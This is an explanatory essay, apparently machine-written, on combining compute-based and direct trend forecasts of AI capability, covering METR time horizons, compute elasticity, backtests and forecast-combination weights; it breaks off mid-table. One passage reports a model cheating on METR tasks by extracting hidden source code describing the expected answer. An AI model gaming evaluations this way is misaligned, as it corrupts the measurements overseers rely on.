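# Combining compute-based and direct trend forecasts of AI capabilities

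## The two kinds of forecast and what they have in common

AI capability forecasts estimate what AI systems will be able to do at a given future date. Developers use them to decide which safety measures to prepare, and governments use them to judge how soon they need rules. Most quantitative forecasts take one of two forms. A *direct trend forecast* extends the past path of a capability measure over calendar time, without modelling its causes. A *compute-chain forecast* starts from future computing power and algorithmic efficiency, which drive capability, and works out step by step what capability they should produce.

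Someone who has both forecasts can choose one, average them, weight them unequally, or build a single model that contains both. Economists and statisticians have studied this choice in other fields since the late 1960s. No published study appears to have compared these options on AI data, so the case for any of them depends on how the two forecasts work and where their errors come from.

### The time horizon and the direct trend

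Comparing the two kinds of forecast requires a quantity that both can predict. The usual choice is the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. This length indicates the task's difficulty, not how long the AI spends on it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's public tracker, notes that AI agents typically finish several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

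Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person anywhere from one second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the researchers estimated the length of the rest. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

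probability of success = σ( β × (log *h* − log *t*) )

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the system's horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the term in brackets is zero and the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth. The horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240) between GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of 110 minutes. Extending the line gives the direct trend forecast, which uses no information about chips, budgets or algorithms.

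The forecaster still has to choose the shape of the curve and how much history to use. METR tried linear and hyperbolic fits on the data up to March 2025 and found that an exponential curve fit much better. Kwa and colleagues already found o3 above the long-run trend line, and when they used only 2024 models, they got a doubling time of 143 days.

The second measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, which gives each model one capability score estimated from many benchmarks together. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the trade-off between the two measures in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Epoch can pool many benchmarks because it does not tie its score to an outside unit such as human hours, but a point on the index has no plain meaning. In this kind of statistical model, the score enters the logistic curve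 directly, where METR uses the logarithm of the horizon. One ECI point is therefore comparable to some fraction of a doubling of the horizon, not to a number of minutes.

### Where the two measures stand

In 2026, METR's older task suite could no longer reliably measure the most capable models. In February, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval that the researcher Ajeya Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

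Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. It added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about one human working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both news accounts are secondhand, and "about a week" is imprecise. The 16-hour notice concerned the older suite, so it does not necessarily apply to this one.

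Old and new slopes give very different forecasts. A year of growth from one working week (40 hours) ends at about 136 hours with the 207-day doubling time and about 400 hours with the 3.6-month doubling time.

*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the ECI in November 2026, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. On software engineering benchmarks alone, however, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164. According to a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch estimates that scores have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, puts the rise at 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

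These readings are all approximate. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of the time horizon, put the historical error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. In March METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. The slope of the trend is more certain than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. A systematic error in those times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Kwa and colleagues explain that the slope is less affected because a sample of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon together, which leaves the trend line about as steep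 as before.

The scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A tenfold gain from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is then much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two look the same on the chart.

### The links of the compute chain

A compute-chain forecast of the same horizon needs more parts. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built one for OpenAI, and it shows the links in order:

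1. Spending. How much money will the developer put into computing for research and development? Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's past spending partly from its tax filings and took the company's own projections up to 2030.
2. Compute. How many operations will that money buy? They assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate.
3. Algorithmic efficiency. How much further does each operation go, thanks to better training methods? An efficiency of 2 means that a developer gets from one unit of compute what used to take two. Their own estimate of the gain is about 3.5 times a year.
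4. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.
5. Capability. What time horizon does a given amount of effective compute produce?

Every link needs its own forecast or assumption, and a mistake in an early link carries through to the end.

### The identity that joins the forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues write *Y* for the time horizon, *C* for training compute and *A* for the algorithmic multiplier, so that effective compute is *A* × *C*. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute through some smooth function. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

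growth of log *Y* = ε × (growth of log *C* + growth of log *A*)

The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by one percent and the algorithms stay the same. All the growth rates are in doublings per year because the logarithms are base 2. If ε is one half, the developer needs two doublings of effective compute for each doubling of the horizon.

A direct trend forecast extends the left side of the equation, and a compute-chain forecast calculates the right side. The equation follows by calculus from the assumption about effective compute, but it is useful for forecasting only if ε stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share their algorithms. A single slope relating the logarithm of the horizon to the logarithm of compute explained about 91% of the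 variation within families, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers had split compute between model size and data. They saw some flattening at the top and do not call the evidence decisive.

Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow fourfold a year. Each doubles twice, so effective compute doubles four times. If ε is one half, the horizon doubles twice a year. Starting from 1 hour today, the compute-based forecast is 4 hours in one year and 16 hours in two. A direct forecast based only on the horizon having doubled every six months gives the same results.

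The agreement is no coincidence if the chain takes its elasticity from the same history. Whitfill and colleagues forecast future horizon growth as past horizon growth divided by past compute growth, times future compute growth. When future compute growth equals past compute growth the two cancel, and the direct trend is all that remains. (A chain with an elasticity from elsewhere, say from a family of models, could disagree with the trend even under steady growth.)

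If compute growth instead falls to one doubling a year while algorithms improve as before, effective compute doubles three times a year and the horizon doubles one and a half times a year. After two years, the compute-based forecast gives a horizon of 8 hours. The direct trend still gives 16 hours because it doesn't use compute as an input.

How far the chain's forecast drops depends on what drives algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, so that after a lag of some months algorithmic growth is proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow half as fast, algorithmic growth then halves too, the horizon doubles once a year, and the forecast for two years out is 4 hours. In their illustration for OpenAI, where compute growth slows from about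 2028, the one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. Those dates now look too late, because at the doubling time that Faisal relays, a direct trend from one working week reaches a month around the middle of 2027. The four-year gap still fairly illustrates how the two forecasts diverge.

The algorithmic term can also change. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November 2026, though Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The blogger thezvi quotes its main finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*: since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on the company's own version of the ECI at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause. In the identity, this leaves algorithmic growth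 or the elasticity. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, with significant uncertainty. A chain that held algorithmic growth at its old rate would have missed the change, as would a trend line fitted to the earlier data.

### Measuring the errors

Horizons grow by multiplication, so it makes sense to measure errors in doublings. The *forecast error* is the base-2 logarithm of the outcome minus the base-2 logarithm of the forecast. If the forecast is 20 hours, an outcome of 40 hours gives an error of +1, and an outcome of 10 hours gives an error of −1. A positive error means the forecast was too low.

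Cotra (2026) gives a real example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 she calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her own median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. If the frontier is about 40 hours, the trend was too low by a little over one doubling and her median by about 0.7 doublings. These errors are rough because METR changed its tasks in between. They are also no larger than the uncertainty in the measurement, so part of any such miss may be measurement error.

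The error from a wrong slope grows with the *forecast range*, meaning how far ahead the forecast looks. A slope that is wrong by half a doubling a year produces an error of half a doubling after one year and two doublings after four. Comparing one method's one-year errors with another's four-year errors would therefore be misleading.

Over several forecasts at the same range, the *bias* is the average error, and the *variance* is the average squared distance of the errors from that average. The *mean squared error* (MSE) is the average of the squared errors, which equals the bias squared plus the variance. Its square root, the RMSE, is measured in doublings, as the errors are. The *error correlation* ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly two forecasts tend to miss in the same direction at the same time.

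The table uses invented errors, in doublings, for four target dates. The direct trend has the same errors throughout. The compute chain appears twice, with errors of the same size but opposite sign. Each average weights the two forecasts equally on the log scale, so 10 hours and 40 hours average to 20 hours.

| Target date | Direct trend | Chain, opposite misses | Average | Chain, similar misses | Average |
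|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Second | −0.5 | +1.0 | +0.25 | −1.0 | −0.75 |
| Third | +1.5 | −1.0 | +0.25 | +1.0 | +1.25 |
| Fourth | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| RMSE | 1.06 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

When the two forecasts miss in opposite directions, their errors have a correlation of −0.92, and the average has an RMSE of 0.25, far below that of either forecast. When their misses are similar, the correlation is +0.92 and the average's RMSE is 0.90, which is worse than that of the chain alone, whose accuracy is the same in both cases.

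The weights don't have to be equal, and the formula for the best weights also uses the size of each forecast's errors and the correlation between them. But weighting cannot remove a bias that the forecasts share. If both are one doubling too low on average, any weighted average of them will be too, as long as the weights add up to one.

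## The case for choosing one of the two forecasts

Combining two forecasts is useful only if neither deserves all the weight. A forecaster who believes that compute drives AI progress might drop the direct trend forecast, because the trend already includes the effect of past compute and gives no information about future compute. Another who distrusts long chains of estimates might drop the compute-based forecast. Both have good arguments. Only one published backtest appears to compare compute with calendar time, and it weakly favours calendar time.

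### Spending plans and supply limits

Some inputs to a compute-chain forecast are visible years ahead. For example, OpenAI has projected its compute spending up to 2030, and Whitfill and colleagues cite an argument by Edelman and Ho that growing lead times will slow the scaling of compute. A trend line through past horizons cannot include this information. It bends only after developers have released several models that fall short of it, so it would show a slowdown well after the slowdown began.

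Whitfill and colleagues derive their link between experimental compute and algorithmic growth from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of growth through research:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^λ / *A*^β

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and *E* is experimental compute, which a developer uses to test ideas rather than to train its final models. The exponent λ determines how much extra experimental compute speeds up discovery, and β determines how much harder the next improvement becomes as the algorithms get better.

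If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic growth eventually becomes steady too. It can only stay steady if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which requires

growth of log *A* = (λ/β) × growth of log *E*

Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this adjustment at a matter of months while compute grows as fast as it does now, so they ignore the transition. They also assume that training and experimental compute keep constant shares of total research and development compute, *R*. Substituting both into the identity for horizon growth gives

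growth of log *Y* = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of log *R*

As long as ε is constant, the horizon's growth rate is a fixed multiple of compute's growth rate.

Dividing past horizon growth by past compute growth gives the whole multiplier at once, so the forecaster doesn't need separate values for ε, λ and β. This makes the chain much less fragile than it first looks. Estimates of these values still allow a rough check. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.454 and quote a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from separate work by Ho and Whitfill, which together give a multiplier of 0.89. OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025, which implies a multiplier close to 1. The two multipliers agree fairly well, although Ho and Whitfill's value comes from a version of the model that also counts researchers' labour.

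### Whether the elasticity stays constant

The forecast depends heavily on ε keeping its value as compute grows. The evidence that ε does so is the test on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Whitfill and colleagues ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks. That gave them 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude of training compute.

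One possible reason for the flattening at the top is that Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, so the larger ones had less data per parameter. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training loss with an ideal split between model size and data. This raised the R², the share of variation that a single slope explains, from 0.906 to 0.949.

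Some flattening remained, so in an appendix Whitfill and colleagues let ε fall as compute grows. The R² rose only a little further, to 0.972, but the compute slowdown now delayed the one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. With diminishing returns, each new doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the last, so the same slowdown causes a longer delay. They therefore treat their main result as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish at all. The change also shows a risk of relying on the chain alone, since two curves that fit the same 30 points almost equally well can disagree by five years about one milestone.

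### How long a slowdown delays a milestone

The slowdown delays the one-month horizon by four years at 50% success, from 2029 to 2033, and by seven years at 80% success. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the remaining growth falls after the slowdown begins. If the rate of horizon growth halves at the start of 2028, for example, a milestone that the trend puts at the start of 2029 arrives one year late, and one that it puts at the start of 2031 arrives three years late. According to Kwa and colleagues, a model's 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, so it needs two or more extra doublings to reach one month, most of them in the slow years.

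By the same arithmetic, the slowdown delays a given horizon less if progress before it is faster than expected. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal relays, the one-month horizon comes before the slowdown in the OpenAI scenario starts. A one-year horizon, about 2,000 working hours, would arrive around the summer of 2028, and halving the growth rate from the start of that year would delay it by only about half a year. The delay predicted by the chain then matters mainly for horizons longer than a year.

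The compute path is also uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues used only OpenAI because it had the most data on both horizons and compute, and they had to guess which chips it used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them. The spending projection, which The Information reported in September 2025, ends in 2030, and they assumed that compute growth would then stay at its 2029–2030 rate. That projection is now more than a year old, and anyone repeating the exercise should replace it. Their web app converts any compute path into a path for the horizon.

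### Research that AI systems do themselves

The rule for algorithmic progress has experimental compute as its only input, so labour, whether from people or AI systems, never limits progress. This assumption excludes a software-only feedback loop, in which AI systems improve their successors' algorithms fast enough to sustain acceleration without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the assumption mainly because it is plausible and keeps the algebra simple.

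Adding human researchers changes little. In one calculation, which gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and assumes OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI labour could matter more because it can grow much faster than a human workforce. Under the same equation and parameter values, each extra doubling of research labour per year would eventually add about 0.29 doublings a year to horizon growth.

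METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far on whether this is happening. Read strictly, the proportional rule would have predicted no change in capability growth, because training compute did not accelerate. The rule's input is total research compute, however, so a surge in experimental compute could explain some acceleration. But according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

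How badly this damages the chain depends on the size of the acceleration, which is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models. The proportional rule is a reasonable approximation at 1.1 but fails to account for most of the progress at 2.9. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but this is weak evidence because it relies on self-reports from informal polls and interviews.

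### What a trend line does without

Fitting the direct trend requires only each model's score and release date. Compute figures are much scarcer. Of the 62 AI systems recorded in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), only seven have both a training compute estimate and a METR horizon.

A trend line also avoids having to split progress into compute and algorithms, which is difficult because the two have grown together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) regresses capability scores on training compute and release date. The result implies that algorithms become about 20 times more efficient each year, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40, but the paper warns that this method struggles to separate compute from algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5 times a year, with an interval of roughly 2 to 37.

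The choice of algorithmic rate matters for any chain that needs it as a separate input. If ε = 0.454 and training compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon after two years is nearly five times longer with 20-fold annual algorithmic gains than with 3.5-fold annual gains. Whitfill and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by using the combined multiplier, but a chain that builds its forecast from separate estimates, such as Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" forecast, can't avoid it.

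Some evidence suggests that release date already captures most of the information compute would add. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.880 between release date and capability across 757 models, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly. However, correlation with release date is an easy test that, by the paper's own account, almost any competent capability measure would pass.

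*One Capability or Many* (2026) bears more directly on the question. It extracts the main factor behind models' benchmark scores and measures how much that factor's share of the common variation falls after adjusting for release date. For the 58 models with known training compute, adjusting for date alone cut the share by 16.5 percentage points, while adjusting for both date and compute cut it by only 9.3. If compute carried a lot of information that date lacked, the joint adjustment should have cut the share more. These estimates are noisy, however. On the study's primary data, adjusting for date cut the share by 14.9 points, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7.

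### Which trend to extend

The case for the direct trend would be stronger if there were only one trend. In a useful check, Kwa and colleagues fit a trend to the 2023–2025 models, leaving out the very short tasks, and compared it with the trend since 2019. The two broadly agreed, although the recent growth rate was about 20% faster. A straight line on a log scale fit well over six years in which the technology changed a good deal.

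Since then, the estimated slope has depended heavily on the period and the tasks. According to the LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year*, METR's January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, shows time horizons growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for METR's plot before the November 2026 update. The table gives these estimates on a common scale, with conversions rounded.

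| Source | Data | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | METR tasks, 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Kwa and colleagues | METR tasks, 2024 models only | 143 days | 5.9 times |
| Kwa and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, late 2023 to 2024 | about 70 days | about 37 times |
| *metr time horizons now 10x year* | METR tasks, before 2024 | about 230 days | about 3 times |
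| *metr time horizons now 10x year* | METR tasks, recent models | about 110 days | about 10 times |
| Newsroom America | METR plot before November 2026 | about 4 months | about 8 times |

The 70-day figure is probably too short. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems, and its human time estimates assume an engineer who already knows the code. Kwa and colleagues found that these estimates were especially low for the easiest problems, which makes weaker models' horizons look too short and growth look too fast.

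Even without that row, the forecaster has to choose between slopes that differ by a factor of two. In 2025, extrapolating from the long window gave a one-month horizon around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Extrapolating from the 2024–2025 window gave a 50% chance of reaching it by the end of 2027. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the short window because it contained only seven frontier models. That was a sensible reason, but the faster slope has been closer so far. In January 2026, Cotra hedged between the two, and her 20th and 80th percentiles for the horizon at the end of the year were 15 and 40 hours. If the frontier horizon is already about one working week, it has reached the top of that range.

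A compute argument could in principle help with this choice. According to the one in the LessWrong post, growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. Presumably, developers can expand this kind of training faster than their total compute only while its share is small. The argument is plausible, but the slowdown hasn't appeared yet. The secondhand figure from November 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months, is equivalent to tenfold growth a year. For most of 2026, extending the recent trend would have been more accurate than correcting it downwards.

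### Trouble with the yardstick

A trend line can only be as reliable as the measure it extends. Costa compared seven systems that METR had scored on both its original task suite and Time Horizon 1.1, and found a slope of 1.206 on the log scale (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). One doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A forecaster who joins the two series without adjusting can mistake the change of test for faster progress.

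Models can also cheat. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

Others doubt that the horizon describes useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research tasks, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR's November results also show weakness on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Kwa and colleagues found earlier that models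 did worse on "messier" tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, so the dispute is now mainly about growth, and a few months of company data are still limited evidence on that question.

A compute chain that takes its multiplier from METR's horizons inherits the same faults, so they are not a reason to prefer it. There may also be no better series to extend. The AI Futures Project, the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's critique *Against the METR graph*.

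### Compute against release date in a backtest

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, ran the only head-to-head test of the two methods. They took 38 openly available models, released between early 2023 and autumn 2024, and tried to predict their scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. They made one set of forecasts from each model's training compute, adjusted for how efficiently the developer had used it, and another from the model's release date.

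They tried three ways of predicting a benchmark score from either compute or date. The one-step method fits an S-shaped curve directly to the score. The two two-step methods first predict a general measure of capability with a straight line, then convert it into a score with an S-shaped curve. One uses the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The other uses PC-1, the single number that best summarises how models' scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together.

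They sorted the models by release date and split the list into four groups of about equal size. To predict each group after the first, they fitted each method on all the earlier groups. This expanding-window backtest keeps later scores out of earlier forecasts. They counted errors only for frontier models, which are those that no model with less compute (or, in the date version, no earlier model) had beaten. The table gives the RMSE on a scale where a perfect benchmark score is 1, so 0.10 is an error of ten percentage points.

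| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo ratings | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date through PC-1 performed best, and release date was a better predictor than compute on both two-step routes. On the one-step route, compute was better by 0.6 of a percentage point.

This ranking rests on very few models. In the scores that Pimpale and colleagues publish for MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, only eight or nine of the 38 models are on the frontier by date, and only about four of these are in the three groups that the methods had to predict. The other benchmarks add scores but not models, so the errors aren't independent, and one odd model could reverse the order. The choice of intermediate measure also changes the compute error more than switching from compute to date does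 on either the one-step or the PC-1 route. Since the frontier by compute and the frontier by date need not contain the same models, the errors in the two columns may come from predictions about different models.

When Pimpale and colleagues tested all models, not only those at the frontier, the ranking reversed and compute predicted better than date. In this test they fitted only the S-shaped curve from each variable to the benchmark scores, and the RMSE was 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for date. Developers release small models all the time, so training compute predicts an arbitrary model's score much better than release date does. Date becomes informative at the frontier, where Pimpale and colleagues suggest it stands in for both better algorithms and growing compute.

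The test also does not compare a direct trend with a full compute chain. The compute routes have no term for algorithmic progress, so they predict the same score for a 2023 model and a 2024 model with equal compute, which puts them at a disadvantage. But they also have the advantage of using the later models' actual compute, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

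The backtest supports a fairly narrow conclusion. For frontier models a few months ahead, release date can predict capabilities about as well as training compute, and possibly better. Some of the test windows lasted only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer periods. The data also contain no sharp slowdown in compute, when the compute-based forecast should do better.

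### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then used release date to make real forecasts. They could not use training compute, because developers no longer published it for most frontier models. They chose Elo ratings as the intermediate measure, although PC-1 had done better, because almost every public frontier model has one.

For SWE-bench Verified, they forecast that in January 2026, models in a simple agent setup, with no special tuning and no extra computing at answer time, would solve 54% of the problems. The best publicly reported systems, with more elaborate tools and prompts, would solve 87%. They expected the best systems to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. They warned that these forecasts might be too cautious because their method left out recent gains from letting models compute longer before answering.

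The public record allows only a partial check. In a comment around August 2025 on tdo's LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), Aaron Staley put the best score at 75%, up from about 64% when *AI 2027* appeared. That left the best systems 12 points to gain in the remaining five months. The 54% forecast is harder to judge because it applies to a particular simple setup, while leaderboard scores come from more elaborate ones.

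The benchmark later turned out to have serious faults. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had released the Verified version, published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark, so a system that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, three points below the forecast. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and memorised solutions would raise scores.

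## The case for averaging the two equally

A ranking that depends on about four frontier models is a weak reason to discard either forecast, and averaging keeps both. The theory comes from Bates and Granger's *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969). They objected to the usual practice of finding the better forecast and ignoring the other. They accepted that this makes sense when the aim is to learn which model is right, but considered it wasteful when the aim is the most accurate forecast, because the rejected forecast usually contains information the other lacks.

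Bates and Granger described two ways one forecast can add information to another. It may use data that the other leaves out, or it may assume a different relationship between the same variables. A compute-chain forecast differs from a direct trend in both ways, since it uses data on computing power and relates capability to effective compute rather than time. Bates and Granger warned that a difference in assumptions alone does not guarantee that a combination will beat the better forecast.

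### Airline passengers and an output index

Bates and Granger's main data were forecasts of airline traffic. In 1963 Barnard averaged two monthly forecasts of the passenger miles flown by the world's airlines. One came from a Box–Jenkins model, which predicts a series from its own past values and past errors, and the other from exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent months more weight. According to Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, the average's errors had a smaller variance than those of either forecast. Bates and Granger then allowed unequal weights, which they calculated from each forecast's past errors. Their combinations could also have a lower mean squared error than either forecast.

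Their second example, an index of output in the gas, electricity and water sector, is closer to the AI case because it combines two ways of extending a trend. Each year from 1950 to 1965, a linear trend and an exponential trend, both fitted only to earlier years, forecast the next value. The table uses recalculated errors that Clements reports, and the figure for equal weights is calculated from his list of yearly errors.

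| Forecast of the output index | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|
| Linear trend | 263.3 |
| Exponential trend | 84.4 |
| 16% linear, 84% exponential | 78.8 |
| Equal average | about 110 |
| Exponential trend, corrected for its past bias | 77.0 |

The 16/84 combination beat the exponential trend by about 7% because the exponential trend was usually too high in the late 1950s, while the linear trend was usually closer or too low. But these weights came from the full set of errors, which nobody had in 1950. Equal weights needed no hindsight but would have done about 30% worse than the exponential trend alone.

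Correcting the exponential trend's bias worked better than combining it with the linear trend. Adding the average of its past errors to each new forecast reduced its squared error to 77.0. Once both forecasts had this correction, no combination with positive weights on both could beat the exponential trend alone. The example therefore gives only weak support for combining and is evidence against equal weights.

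### The best weight for two forecasts

The formula for the best weight shows why equal weights failed here and when they would succeed. Call the two forecast errors *e*₁ and *e*₂. Give the first forecast the weight *w* and the second the weight 1 − *w*. Because the weights add up to one, the combined error is the same weighted average of the two errors:

*e* = *w* *e*₁ + (1 − *w*) *e*₂

Suppose that neither forecast is biased. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be their RMSEs and *r* their error correlation. Squaring the combined error and taking the average gives

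MSE = *w*² *s*₁² + (1 − *w*)² *s*₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*) *r* *s*₁ *s*₂

The product *r* *s*₁ *s*₂ is the covariance of the errors, which is positive when the forecasts tend to miss in the same direction. Plotted against *w*, the MSE is a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point is where the slope is zero:

2*w* *s*₁² − 2(1 − *w*) *s*₂² + 2(1 − 2*w*) *r* *s*₁ *s*₂ = 0

Solving for *w* gives the best weight on the first forecast:

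*w*\* = (*s*₂² − *r* *s*₁ *s*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r* *s*₁ *s*₂)

With this weight, the MSE is

*s*₁² *s*₂² (1 − *r*²) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r* *s*₁ *s*₂)

which is never higher than the better forecast's own MSE. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, *w*\* is one half whatever the correlation. If their errors are uncorrelated, each forecast's weight is inversely proportional to its MSE.

Only the ratio of the RMSEs matters for the weights. Let the first forecast be the better one, and let *k* be the larger RMSE divided by the smaller. Then the formula becomes

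*w*\* = (*k*² − *rk*) / (1 + *k*² − 2*rk*)

The worse forecast gets the remaining weight, (1 − *rk*) / (1 + *k*² − 2*rk*). When *rk* is greater than one, this weight is negative and the better forecast's weight is above one. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) give the same condition in *The forecast combination puzzle* for several forecasts when only one pair is correlated.

The worse forecast gets a negative weight when it usually misses in the same direction as the better one, but by more. Suppose *k* is 1.5 and *r* is 0.9. For any given error of the better forecast, the worse forecast's error is on average *rk* = 1.35 times as large. If the better forecast is 20 hours and the worse one is 40 hours, both are probably too high. The formula gives weights of 1.64 and −0.64, and applying them to the logs of the forecasts gives a combined forecast of about 13 hours. On average, this combination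 has an RMSE 12% below that of the better forecast.

That gain depends on knowing *r*. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the forecaster uses the weights for 0.9, the combined forecast's RMSE is 42% higher than the better forecast's. With a plain average, it would be only about 9% higher.

### When equal weights beat the better forecast

Setting *w* to one half gives the MSE of the plain average:

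MSE of the average = *s*₁² (1 + *k*² + 2*rk*) / 4

This is lower than the better forecast's MSE, *s*₁², when

*k*² + 2*rk* < 3

The condition holds when *k* is below √(*r*² + 3) − *r*. The table gives this limit for several correlations. The last column shows how much averaging reduces the RMSE when the two forecasts are equally accurate, which is the most favourable case for equal weights.

| Error correlation *r* | Largest tolerable *k* | Cut in RMSE when *k* = 1 |
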